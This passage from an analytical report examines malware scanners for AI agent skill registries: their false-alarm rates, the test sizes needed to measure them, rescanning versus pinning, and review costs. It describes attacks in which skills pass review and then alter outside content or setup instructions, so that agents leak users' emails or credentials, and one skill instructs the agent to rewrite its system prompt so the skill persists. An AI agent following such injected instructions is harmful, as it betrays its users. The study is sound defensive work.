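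The lowest figure, 0.16%, also has errors. Liu and colleagues meant it as a minimum because they could not activate many dormant triggers. But when Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign and put 28 in intermediate categories. Counting only the 95 would lower the estimate to about 0.10%. Working out exactly how much of the whole gap comes from definitions and how much from error would require reliable labels for a random sample from each registry, which these studies don't have.

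### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

In a registry of N skills with prevalence p, a scanner with true positive rate t and false positive rate f raises tpN correct flags and f(1 − p)N false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flagged skill is malicious:

odds = (t / f) × (p / (1 − p)).

The second factor is the odds that a skill is malicious before anyone scans it. A flag multiplies those odds by t/f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the starting odds are 1 to 624. The sandbox system Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) had a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 8%, so one of its flags multiplies the odds by 11, which raises them to only about 1 to 57.

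The following illustrative calculation combines the number of skills on ClawHub in June 2026 (65,175), the prevalence that Liu and colleagues found on two other registries in January, and the rates that Lan and Xiao measured for RSA on 100 skills.

- Malicious skills: 65,175 × 0.0016 ≈ 104
- Malicious skills caught: 104 × 0.88 ≈ 92
- False alarms: 65,071 × 0.08 ≈ 5,206
- Precision: 92 / (92 + 5,206) ≈ 1.7%

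For a flag to be right half the time, the number of false alarms must equal the number of correct flags. Setting the odds to 1 gives

f = t × p / (1 − p) = 0.88 × 0.0016 / 0.9984 ≈ 0.14%.

RSA's measured rate is more than 50 times that. Prevalence is the least certain number in the calculation, so the next table varies it and holds RSA's rates fixed. The first row uses the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues confirmed. The third uses the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found among 66,157 in April, and the last uses Koi's count from mid-February.

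| Prevalence | Malicious skills | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False positive rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 63 | 55 | 5,209 | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 0.16% | 104 | 92 | 5,206 | 1.7% | 0.14% |
| 0.95% | 618 | 544 | 5,165 | 9.5% | 0.84% |
| 7.7% | 5,019 | 4,417 | 4,812 | 48% | 7.3% |

During a campaign like ClawHavoc, nearly half of such a detector's flags would be correct. After the registry removed the malicious skills, the same detector would produce mostly false alarms.

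Liu and colleagues similarly calculate that Cisco's scanner had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection, even assuming it caught all 157 skills they confirmed as malicious. The calculation counts any attack they failed to confirm as a false alarm, so the true precision could be higher.

### How large a test has to be

A test on a few dozen harmless skills can't show that a scanner's false positive rate is near 0.14%. RSA wrongly flagged 4 of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. On ClawHub, that would mean about 2,000 to 12,000 false alarms.

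Suppose a scanner raises no alarms at all in a test on n harmless skills. If its real false positive rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of f or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

For a target false-alarm rate of f = 0.141%, a scanner must check n = 2,123 harmless skills without a false alarm. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 3,360 skills. To have a good chance of passing, the scanner needs a real false-alarm rate well below the target. At half the target rate, it would get through 2,123 skills without a false alarm only about 22% of the time.

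A scanner that catches fewer attacks needs a lower false positive rate to give even odds that a flagged skill is malicious. In the test by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's static rules classified none of 591 harmless skills as malicious, but they caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. At that detection rate, even odds would require a false positive rate of about 0.012%. Showing that the rules meet it would take a test of about 25,000 harmless skills with no false alarms.

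The harmless skills also have to resemble those in a real registry. Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 harmless skills and recorded no false positives, with a 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate reaching 1.4%. But those skills were generated for the test, and he acknowledges that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be harder to recognise as harmless. For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang and colleagues ran the same tool on skills from other sources and found a false positive rate of 49.9%. The precision that Zhao and colleagues measured implies a rate of roughly 68% on their collection. The confidence interval from the first test doesn't account for this difference, because it covers only chance variation among skills of the same kind.

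A random sample of 2,123 skills from a registry would be realistic, but at 0.16% prevalence about three of them would be malicious, so people would have to review the sample to know which flags were false. At such low rates, a few wrong labels could decide whether the scanner passed. Copies are also a problem, because a thousand variations on one template are not a thousand independent tests for false alarms.

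### What semantic analysis can do about false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the detectors used a language model in at least one version, and the ranges below cover three different models.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | 7% | 0% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 36% | 12% |
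| SkillSpector, rules only | 52% | 17% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 85% | 50% |
| A.I.G | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| Skill Vetter | 92–95% | 6–31% |

The best version of Skill Vetter caught 93% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, about 2.3% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. The false positive rates may also be higher in a real registry, because registries contain many skills with legitimate aims but risky behaviour, which the researchers left out.

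Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings to learn why the detectors raised false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings, and nearly half of these described ordinary communication with a service. For example, one detector blocked clawcall, which makes phone calls for its user, because the skill sent its API key to ClawCall, the company that had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but in almost half of these the detector had misread the code or text. One tool wrongly flagged a JavaScript function declaration as a command to run new code.

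Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than others. A better code parser should recognise a function declaration. For clawcall, the scanner needs data on who owns the destination. The same data distinguishes the legitimate spending tracker from rankaj, the weather tool that stole AI keys.

A language model can reduce false positives if the scanner lets it reject earlier findings. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove the rules' findings, so adding it raised the false positive rate from 12% to 17% or 18%. SkillSpector uses a second model pass to discard findings it can't confirm. This lowered the rate from 17% to 7% and 10% with two models but raised it to 22% with GPT-5.4. Skill Vetter's rate varied even more, from 6% or 7% with two models to 31% with GPT-5.4, which caught only about two percentage points more of the malicious skills.

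Another option is to act only on the most serious findings. In *SkillGate* (2026), one scanner restricted in this way wrongly flagged 11 of 1,500 harmless files but caught only 18% of the malicious ones. SkillGate itself wrongly flagged an average of 17 of the same harmless files, or 1.13%. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, only about 12% of the skills SkillGate flagged would be malicious, even if it caught every attack and had the same false positive rate on whole skills.

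The trade-off was worse when Wang and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar sources, where none combined a high true positive rate with a low false positive rate. Their text classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Cisco's local scanner and SkillSpector's static rules each flagged about 1% or less of the harmless skills, but Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious ones and SkillSpector's rules caught none.

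### What running a skill or tracing its origin adds

A sandbox can show whether a suspicious instruction has any harmful effect. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, adding sandbox evidence cut false alarms from 21 to 5 among 60 harmless skills. A sandbox run could clear a skill that quotes a dangerous command only as an example, because the agent would have no reason to execute it. But a run of clawcall would record the key leaving the machine, and clearing the skill would still require evidence that ClawCall had issued the key.

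Behavioural detectors have false positive rates well above the rate needed for a flagged skill to have even odds of being malicious. SkillDetonate, which has one of the lower rates, wrongly flagged 2% of 150 harmless skills. At that rate it would raise about 1,300 false alarms on ClawHub. A test of 150 harmless skills is also too small to show that a detector meets the necessary rate, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of nearly 2%.

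Provenance can supply some of the missing facts about a destination. If a registry had verified that clawcall's publisher also ran the ClawCall service, sending a key there would look normal. Comparing skills with their repositories can also clear many alarms. When Holzbauer and colleagues did this, only 0.52% of their sampled cases remained. Exact matching against known malicious files should produce almost no false alarms if the original verdicts were right, but it can only catch copies.

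Judging skills by their origin can also turn a mistake about one skill into mistakes about many. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installs on Skills.sh, but 105 of the 171 repositories associated with those skills (61.4%) contained at least one skill that any scanner had flagged. If each skill independently had a 16% chance of being flagged, a repository with five skills would have a 58% chance of containing a flagged one. A registry that suspected everything from the same origin after one flag would therefore penalise honest authors for publishing several skills.

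Requiring several detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each detector had RSA's rates and made its errors independently, precision at 0.16% prevalence would rise to about 16% with two detectors and 68% with three. However, a system that required all three to agree would catch only 68% of malicious skills. Real detectors also often make the same mistakes, so the gain in precision would probably be smaller.

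Human review can make the final list much more precise. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two reviewers agreed on the verdict for 158 flagged skills and judged 131 of them malicious, a precision of 83%. That figure excludes the skills they disagreed on, which probably include the hardest cases.

### Honest authors and their appeals

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes the problem from an author's side, presenting a library of more than 150 skills for research agents. An automated scan did not mark 16 of them as safe, and 11 had at least one critical finding. Eight of those 11 name an environment variable that looks like a credential, which the maintainers attribute to skills reading their own API keys to call their own services. Other findings concerned combinations of skills, and one listed nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible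 chain for leaking it.

The maintainers publish the scan results, explain how they assess them, offer a way to contest findings, and ask readers to check each finding against the skill. This helps, but the maintainers are judging their own work. A registry can't simply accept the same explanation from every publisher, because an attacker could also claim that a key was for the skill's own service.

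In the illustration for ClawHub, a reviewer would see about 57 false alarms for every real attack. If the registry hid every flagged skill until its author won an appeal, thousands of harmless skills would be unavailable. Faster appeals would restore them sooner, but a reviewer who had just cleared 50 harmless skills might clear a malicious one by mistake.

Manual confirmation doesn't remove the risk to skill authors. The registries deleted all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, including 34 that Yang and colleagues judged benign. To avoid damaging reputations, Liu and colleagues gave the skills anonymous identifiers and withheld the authors' names and repository addresses.

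### Users' attention

Yang and colleagues also collected scan reports for about 85,000 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of them and advised against installing 45.8%. Users who followed that advice would lose access to almost half the registry, and those who installed several of these skills without trouble might start to ignore the warnings, including the few about real attacks.

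Holzbauer and colleagues warn that high flag rates could confuse users and reduce trust in the registries, although they didn't test how users respond. False alarms are more disruptive when a scanner runs while somebody is working. *SkillGate* reports that two simpler scanners often rated harmless files as severe enough to interrupt the developer. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research on software packages in which repository administrators wanted false positive rates close to zero, but the detectors did not achieve this.

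### Warnings about risk

Defenders of these scanners can argue that many supposed false alarms are accurate warnings, because users may want to know that a skill can run unsafe commands, spend money or read private files, whatever its author intended. *Agent Skills in the Wild* recommends treating findings on security tools as "requires manual review" rather than as confirmation of malice.

The human audit by Xiong and Zhang supports this reply. It counted a flag as right if the skill raised any definite concern worth a person's review. By that broader standard, 67.4% of the language-model scanner's flags were right, compared with 1.7% in the illustration about malice. The two figures come from different scanners and samples, but the difference suggests that precision depends strongly on what a flag is supposed to mean. The language-model scanner still flagged about 19% of the skills that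 the reviewers thought needed no warning.

This defence justifies a warning that users can read and assess, but not hiding a skill or banning its author. Those steps require evidence of malice or of a danger serious enough to outweigh the harm to an honest publisher. Yang and colleagues assess intent and harm separately. They call a skill "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could cause harm, and "suspicious" if they can't determine the intent. A registry could show a warning for either and reserve bans for confirmed malice.

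Even accurate warnings are of little use if nearly every skill has one. A specific message would help more than a general instruction not to install. For example, a warning that clawcall sends an API key to ClawCall would let users decide whether they expect that from a phone-call service.

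## Whether a verdict still holds after a skill changes

A verdict applies to what a scanner examined at a particular time. The skills.sh audit page *domain-expired-opportunity-finder* (2026), for example, records that Snyk analysed the skill of that name on 17 May 2026. Someone who installs the skill months later may still be relying on that check. Programmers call the gap between checking something and using it "time of check to time of use". An attacker who can change a skill during this gap can submit a harmless version for review and make it malicious afterwards.

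### How a reviewed skill changes

ClawHub scans each new version of a skill before listing it, but on Skills.sh an author can change the files behind a listing without submitting anything to the registry.

A skill's behaviour can also change through outside content, such as a web page or data feed that the skill tells the agent to read. *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe* (2025), a study of add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant, defines dynamic content as any resource that can change a skill's responses without new code or redeployment. Skills for weather, transport or financial data can't work without it, so a registry can't ban it entirely. An AI agent may also treat the text it fetches as instructions.

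Outside content can turn harmful even if the skill's author is honest. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that Manifold Security found 349 agent skills citing placeholder domains that led to scams. A placeholder domain is an example address in documentation that the author usually doesn't expect anyone to visit.

A new owner may leave every file unchanged at first but can make either of the other changes later. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose abandoned repositories a stranger could take over. AIR, a company that sells security for agents, claims in its September 2026 post *Plugin4Shell* that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. The websites that skills refer to can also change owners. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks*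 (2026) reports that 20% of the domains registered in the first half of the year, or about 65,000 a day, had been used before. That figure includes registrations by ordinary buyers, but an attacker who buys an old domain also gets its reputation.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, AIR showed how outside content can make a verdict obsolete. It built a skill called brand-landingpage, published it through a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, as well as those used by Skills.sh, rated the skill safe, according to The Hacker News (2026). The skill's files contained no malicious code, but they pointed to content that AIR could change after the review. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed that content to make agents send their users' email addresses to AIR. The altered content did nothing else.

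AIR used those messages to count the agents it had reached and reported about 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts. If the figure is right, it is more informative than a download count, because each of those agents acted on the changed content. But it comes from AIR alone, and the company was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the number but cites The Hacker News, so it isn't independent confirmation. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of the agents, but collecting email addresses doesn't show that it controlled them.

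Others have verified parts of AIR's account. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub. In September, three months after AIR's report, he found the file still public and free of malicious code. He also notes that an honest author could have written the same instructions. The Hacker News is cautious about the number of agents AIR claims to have reached, but accepts the method because the scanners examine only the submitted package and others have independently demonstrated the weakness. The evidence for the blind spot is therefore good, even if AIR reached far fewer agents than it claims.

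A scanner can at least warn that a skill depends on outside content. Snyk rated the skill it audited in May medium risk because the skill reads archived web pages that could influence the agent's decisions. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend*, a review of a similar landing-page skill with no known link to AIR, advises users to make the agent ask before it installs supporting software. But users can't learn from either warning what the outside content will be next month. There would also be many such warnings. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installs, that take instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026).

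### Zenity's cloned skills

A real attacker had more than three weeks to exploit the gap on Skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies were harmless when they first appeared on the registry.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a GitHub organisation with a name resembling Paperclip's and copies the real project. |
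| 5 July | Skills.sh first shows installs of the copied skills, which are still clean. |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository. |
| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful instructions to the skills' setup documents. |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. |

The skill files had no harmful behaviour yet on 8 July, so a scanner would have been right to pass them, and a behavioural test that ran only those files would have found nothing. The best early evidence was provenance, since a days-old account was publishing a copy of a known project under a very similar name. Checking whether the skills fitted their repository would probably have reassured the reviewer, because the attacker had copied the whole project.

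The malicious skills stayed available for 22 days after the change on 11 July. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages and one family of skills are too few to compare the registries in general, but this attacker's skills lasted much longer than the packages did.

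The copied skills had more than 1.7 million installs when they were removed. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people that represents, because Skills.sh counts installs rather than users and the total combines several related skills. Several individual skills had close to 300,000 installs each, so six such skills would account for almost the whole total. People or automated systems may therefore have installed the family as a set, in which case there were closer to 300,000 separate installations.

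Some of the installs also happened before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. These were probably a small share, because that day's trending list showed only 46,600 installs across six skills. Later installs didn't necessarily lead to theft, because the agent had to reach and follow the harmful setup instructions. Zenity advises treating a machine as compromised only if the malware ran. However, the total doesn't include copies of the instructions in other repositories.

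Displayed counts can also be false. The security company Silverfort found that outsiders could inflate download numbers on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. Zenity's account doesn't show that this happened on Skills.sh. The 1.7 million figure is good evidence that the skills looked popular, but it can't establish the number of victims.

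### Rescanning, monitoring and pinning

A registry can rescan its skills, users can monitor what their agents do, or they can pin a version and record every change. Each remedy handles some kinds of change better than others.

| | Rescanning | Monitoring in use | Pinning with a record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Catches it if the scanner recognises the harm | Catches harmful behaviour when it starts | Keeps it out until the user accepts it |
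| Outside content | Misses it unless the scanner fetches that content | Catches harmful behaviour when it starts | Misses it unless the pin also covers that content |
| Change of owner | Misses it unless the registry checks ownership again | Misses it until behaviour changes | Keeps the old files, and the record can show the new owner |
| How long users stay exposed | Until a scan catches the change and the user removes the skill | Until the monitor blocks the action or someone acts on an alert | Not exposed to new versions, but exposed indefinitely to outside content and old flaws |
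| Cost to users | False alarms that make useful skills unavailable | Interruptions and less privacy | Delayed security fixes and time spent reviewing updates |

ClawHub scans new versions before listing them, so its daily rescan is mainly useful for catching old files that the scanners misjudged. The rescan can catch such a file after an antivirus company adds newly discovered malware to its database.

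Repeated scans also create repeated chances of a false alarm, especially if a language model gives different answers about the same files. Suppose a harmless skill has a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each daily scan, independently of the other days. Its chance of at least one false flag in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

Real errors on unchanged files are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. A registry could reduce the problem by getting a second opinion before hiding a skill whose files hadn't changed.

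The scanner would have to fetch every linked page on each pass to catch changes in outside content. Even then, it might not receive the same content as a user. The scam redirects that Manifold found were cloaked (shown only to some visitors), and the researchers observed them on Macs. A detection also doesn't protect users until the registry acts on it. When Snyk published its study of skills earlier in 2026, eight of the malicious skills it had confirmed were still public on ClawHub.

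Monitoring doesn't depend on how the skill changed. The malware in Zenity's case looked for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine, and a monitor could easily distinguish that search from ordinary work. But a monitor that only keeps a log can't prevent the theft of credentials. Zenity Labs advises organisations to search their network logs for connections to the attacker's server and compare them with traces on each machine. This helps find victims, who then have to replace any credentials the malware could have read.

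AIR sells a system meant to prevent theft by rechecking an agent's add-ons and blocking untrusted instructions as the agent runs. According to SiliconANGLE, Bogomil Balkansky of Sequoia Capital told TechCrunch that the problem is "not a scanning problem" but one of continuous re-verification. Sequoia invested in AIR, so he has a financial interest in that view, but the Zenity case supports it. However, a monitor strict enough to block every new destination would also interrupt many legitimate skills.

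Pinning is the most direct protection against a harmful update. A user who pinned one of the copied Paperclip skills on 8 July would have kept its clean files, but someone who pinned it on 12 July would have kept the malicious ones, even after the registry removed the listing. Pinning also works only if the agent installs the pinned version. AIR reported in September that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install plugin code other than the pinned version, and that users had to update these agents to fix the problem.

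The record of changes is useful even to people who don't pin versions. Zenity used the repository's history to establish when the skills became malicious, so users can compare that date with when they installed or updated them. This is harder on ClawHub if the owner has deleted old versions.

Pinning could cover outside content if the author copied the linked document into the skill's folder, or if the agent rejected a page whose hash had changed. Either method would work for setup instructions, but not for a weather forecast, which has to change. A weather skill could still pin its instructions and fetch only the data, although the agent might mistake text in the data for an instruction.

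### A skill altered on day 10

Suppose a registry approves a skill on day 0 and rescans it at noon every day. An attacker alters it at 3 p.m. on day 10. The next scan, 21 hours later, detects the harm at once, and the registry immediately hides the skill.

The outcome depends on what the attacker changed and what each user had done. In the last column, the scanner examines only the skill's files.

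| User | Attacker publishes a new version | Attacker changes outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Installed on day 5 and never updates | Safe | Exposed from the next use |
| Installed on day 5 and updates automatically | Exposed after the update | Exposed from the next use |
| Installed and pinned the approved version on day 5 | Safe | Exposed from the next use |
| Installs at 6 p.m. on day 10 | Exposed | Exposed |
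| Tries to install on day 12 | Safe, because the registry has hidden the skill | Can still install it and is exposed |

A user who installs the new version at 6 p.m. and runs it that evening could lose their credentials before the noon scan. The registry's action on day 11 prevents further installations but leaves the skill on that user's machine. After the Zenity case, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that people who had already installed the skills still had to remove them by hand. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported that another skill Zenity found contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the skill would return after deletion.

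Twenty-one hours is much shorter than 22 days, but a popular skill can still reach many machines in that time. The copied Paperclip skills averaged about 60,000 installs a day between 5 July and 2 August. At that rate, a 21-hour window would allow roughly 53,000 installs, with the same uncertainty about how many people they represent.

The example also assumes that the scanner succeeds on its first attempt. Let d be the time between scans, q the chance that each scan catches the altered skill, and h the time the registry takes to hide it. If the attacker makes the change at a random time and each scan is independent, the average time until the registry hides the skill is

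d(1/q − 1/2) + h.

With daily scans and no delay in hiding the skill, the average exposure is about 0.6 days if q is 90% and 1.5 days if q is 50%. The real average could be much longer, because a scanner that misses a file today will often miss the same file tomorrow. If the scanner never scans the outside content, q is zero and rescanning alone never ends the exposure.

A monitor that blocked the first transfer of credentials would prevent the theft in either column.

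Suppose that on day 10 the skill only changes owner, and the new owner publishes a harmful version on day 20. Neither the file scans nor the monitor would find anything wrong before day 20. An ownership record would give users ten days' warning, but many transfers are harmless, and the warning alone wouldn't justify removing the skill.

### Updates that fix a flaw

The change on day 10 could also be an honest author's fix for a security flaw. A user who had pinned the earlier version would then keep the flaw, while users who update automatically would get the fix. If the user reviews updates every 30 days and a fix can arrive at any time, the average delay is 15 days plus the time the review takes. Nobody appears to have measured this delay for real skills.

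One compromise is to accept each new version only after a fixed waiting period, hoping that somebody else finds any malware first. A one-day wait would have been enough for the attacker's PyPI packages. Even a two-week wait would have failed for the copied Paperclip skills, because the malicious version was still available after 22 days. It would also have delayed every legitimate fix by two weeks.

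A user can shorten the delay by reviewing only the differences between the pinned version and the new one, which also makes an unexplained download or a new destination easier to notice. Skipping the review for updates described as urgent security fixes would be risky, because an attacker could describe a malicious update that way.

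## What each approach costs as registries grow

Every rescan, sandbox run and manual review takes money or somebody's time, and the total grows with the registry. Cost is also the main practical objection to running every skill, which Koc and colleagues consider difficult across a whole registry. Judging by the figures published so far, machine time is a smaller obstacle than human review of flagged skills.

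### How much there is to check

Xiong and Zhang compared snapshots of ClawHub and found that it almost doubled from 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, a net gain of about 350 skills a day. Growth then slowed to about 130 a day, and ClawHub had 68,096 listings on 14 July.

Net growth understates the work because some listings disappear while others arrive. Only 63,574 of the June listings were still visible in July. The other 4,522 July listings must have been new or newly visible, about 206 a day. March was much busier, with authors creating 26,229 of the skills visible in June, or about 850 a day.

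Other catalogues are far larger. Wang and colleagues report that SkillsMP had more than 546,000 skills in March. Liu and colleagues report that a later crawl in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills as their January collection of 98,380, which would be about 1.2 million. These catalogues overlap heavily because many of them point to the same GitHub repositories.

Registries can't rely on users to do much of the checking. In June, 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. A star doesn't show that anyone read the files. The most downloaded tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of downloads, while half of all skills had 515 or fewer.

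### From skills to checks

A simple model of the total cost is

C = N × v × r × c + F × h × w,

where

- N is the number of skills
- v is the average number of versions per skill
- r is the average number of times the registry checks each version
- c is the price of one check
- F is the number of flags that people review
- h is the time they spend on each flag, in hours
- w is the cost of an hour of their time.

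Xiong and Zhang found that 41.32% of ClawHub's June listings had more than one version. Listings therefore averaged at least 1.41 versions each, which makes at least 92,100 versions to check.

At one cent per check, scanning the current version of all 65,175 skills once would cost about $650, but rescanning them every day for a year would take 23.8 million checks and cost about $238,000.

A registry doesn't have to repeat every scan and review. It can reuse a result for unchanged files until the scanner or its list of known malware changes, and it can record that a reviewer has cleared a flag. Exact copies can also share a result. About a fifth of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded were copies of others in their collection. The registry would still have to check each copy's publisher separately, because an attacker can republish an honest author's files to build a reputation.

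### The price of reading, running and tracing

Developers report costs in different units, and some report none. The last column below scales the published figures to ClawHub's 65,175 skills.

| Method | Reported cost | One pass over ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Repository comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues | $0.0021 to $0.0097 per skill | About $140 to $630 |
| SkillSieve, without a sandbox | About $0.04 for each of the 14% of skills that reach a language model | About $365 |
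| Semia | Under $1 per skill in most cases | Up to about $65,000 |
| Sandbox pipeline by Liu and colleagues | 72 hours on a 64-core server for 98,380 skills, with no token or money cost | About 48 hours on the same server, plus model calls |
| Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) | None | Unknown |

The cost of semantic analysis depends mainly on how much text a language model processes, how often, and what the provider charges. Pattern rules run on the registry's own machines and cost almost nothing.

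The lower price for the repository comparison depends on prompt caching, where the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about $24 for 3,000 skills, including retries, or $0.008 each, which is nearer the upper price. The ClawHub figure is only an illustration, because the study excluded ClawHub's skills. It also omits the cost of running the two scanners that selected the skills for comparison.

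Semia costs more because of its repeated translation step. Wen and colleagues report that the step takes a few minutes per skill, while the queries take less than a second. At a dollar per skill, checking 206 new listings a day would cost about $75,000 a year, while rescanning the whole registry daily would cost almost $24 million.

The computing time needed for behavioural analysis grows with the number and length of test runs. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate three to five times, for up to a minute each time. Four such runs for every ClawHub skill would take up to 4,345 container-hours. Each container had 2 GB of memory, so a server with 256 GB could hold at most 128 of them. If memory were the only limit, one server could finish in about 34 hours.

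The agent in each container also needs a language model, and every cent spent on the model per run would add about $2,600 to the pass. RSA also makes model calls before and after the test runs. Lan and Xiao don't report how many tokens RSA uses or how long it takes, so their results show how well it detects malicious skills but not whether a registry could afford to run it on every skill.

The number of runs can also grow quickly if a test tries to activate dormant triggers. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a file exists, have 1,024 combinations. Running every ClawHub skill for one minute under each combination would occupy a single container for 127 years. RSA avoids this by choosing conditions that seem relevant to each skill.

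Running only the skills that a filter selects saves even more computing time. Liu and colleagues ran the 4,287 skills that their static search had selected, which took at most about 360 container-hours. Running all 98,380 could have taken 8,200 container-hours, but it might also have revealed attacks that the search missed.

Some of the work in provenance analysis grows with the number of publishers and repositories rather than the number of skills. A registry that checks who controls a repository can apply the answer to every skill in it. The 125,928 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected through Skills.sh came from 9,431 repositories, or about 13 skills per repository, and on SkillsDirectory the ratio was about 23 to one. The registry still has to compare each skill with its repository separately, but it only has to download the repository once.

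Finding related skills can also take few resources. Liu and colleagues traced 85 malicious skills to one publisher. The skills shared 26 identical lines, and the researchers estimate that a similarity check could have caught the whole group with trivial computation. Human work, such as settling disputes over publishers' names, is harder to spread over many skills.

### Reviewing the flags

If 0.16% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, RSA would raise roughly 5,300 flags. At 15 minutes per flag, one person would need about 1,325 hours, or 33 working weeks, to review them. Requiring two independent reviewers, as Liu and colleagues did, would double the hours.

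The 15-minute review time is an assumption and could be far off. Wen and colleagues say that an auditor can confirm or dismiss a Semia finding in seconds, because each one comes with the path that triggered it. But Semia found critical risks in more than half of the skills it scanned. If it flagged half of ClawHub, reviewing those skills would take about 270 hours at 30 seconds each, or about 8,100 hours at 15 minutes each. Half a minute may be enough to see that a skill lacks an approval step, but deciding whether its author meant harm usually takes longer.

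A small change in the false positive rate can therefore save more than switching to a cheaper model. Lan and Xiao tested RSA with and without its knowledge base, which holds known attack patterns and lessons from earlier runs. Without it, RSA flagged 16% of the harmless skills instead of 8% and caught fewer of the malicious ones. On ClawHub, the higher rate would mean about 10,500 flags and 2,600 hours of review, so the knowledge base would save about 1,300 hours per pass. The evidence is thin, however, since the difference was four skills out of 50.

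The review workload is also hard to predict from a developer's own results. At the 0.4% flag rate from its developers' scan, MalSkills would produce about 270 flags on ClawHub, which would take 67 hours to review. At the false positive rate of about 60% that Zhao and colleagues found in their retest, the reviews would take almost 9,800 hours. A registry would need to try the scanner on a random sample of its own skills before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

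Once a registry has worked through its existing skills, new ones are more manageable. With RSA's error rates, 206 new listings a day would produce about 17 flags and four hours of review. March's 850 a day would have produced about 69 flags and 17 hours of review. New versions of old skills would add more flags and more hours of review. A registry staffed for an average month would build up a backlog during a boom, when attackers could hide a campaign among thousands of legitimate new skills.

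### Every pair of skills

Checking skills in combination takes far more work than checking them one at a time. A registry of N skills contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the registry roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

| Skills | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 33,399 (ClawHub in March) | 558 million | 6.2 trillion |
| 65,175 (ClawHub in June) | 2.1 billion | 46 trillion |

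Checking every pair of ClawHub's June listings would cost about $4.5 million, even at $0.0021 per pair, the lowest price in the repository study. Running each pair in a sandbox for one minute would take more than 4,000 years of container time. At 206 new listings a day, the registry would gain about 13 million pairs daily.

Most of those pairs will never be on the same machine. Suppose 100,000 users each have 20 skills. Together they have at most 19 million different pairs, less than 1% of the total, and checking those would cost no more than $40,000 at the same price. The real number of pairs would be lower because many users install the same popular skills.

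To limit its checks in this way, a registry would need a record of which skills each person has installed. This record would be sensitive and might be incomplete. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counts out of their analysis because the reported data undercounts installations. The record would also omit skills that a user got elsewhere.

The agent could do the check on the user's machine instead. Adding a twenty-first skill would create only 20 new pairs to check, and the list of skills would stay private. But the user would pay for the model calls and have to deal with any warnings. SkillProbe labels each skill once by its risky inputs and outputs, which costs even less, but the combinations it finds would still need testing.

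### Choosing what to review first

As a registry grows, it can closely examine a smaller share of its skills on a fixed budget. A thousand reviewer-hours allow 4,000 reviews of 15 minutes each, which would have covered 12% of ClawHub in March and 6% in June.

The next table shows how much manual work several simple rules would create, again assuming 15 minutes per skill. "Privileged" refers to twelve kinds of capability that Xiong and Zhang looked for, such as running shell commands, using the network or reading credentials.

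| Skills to review | Number | Reviewer-hours |
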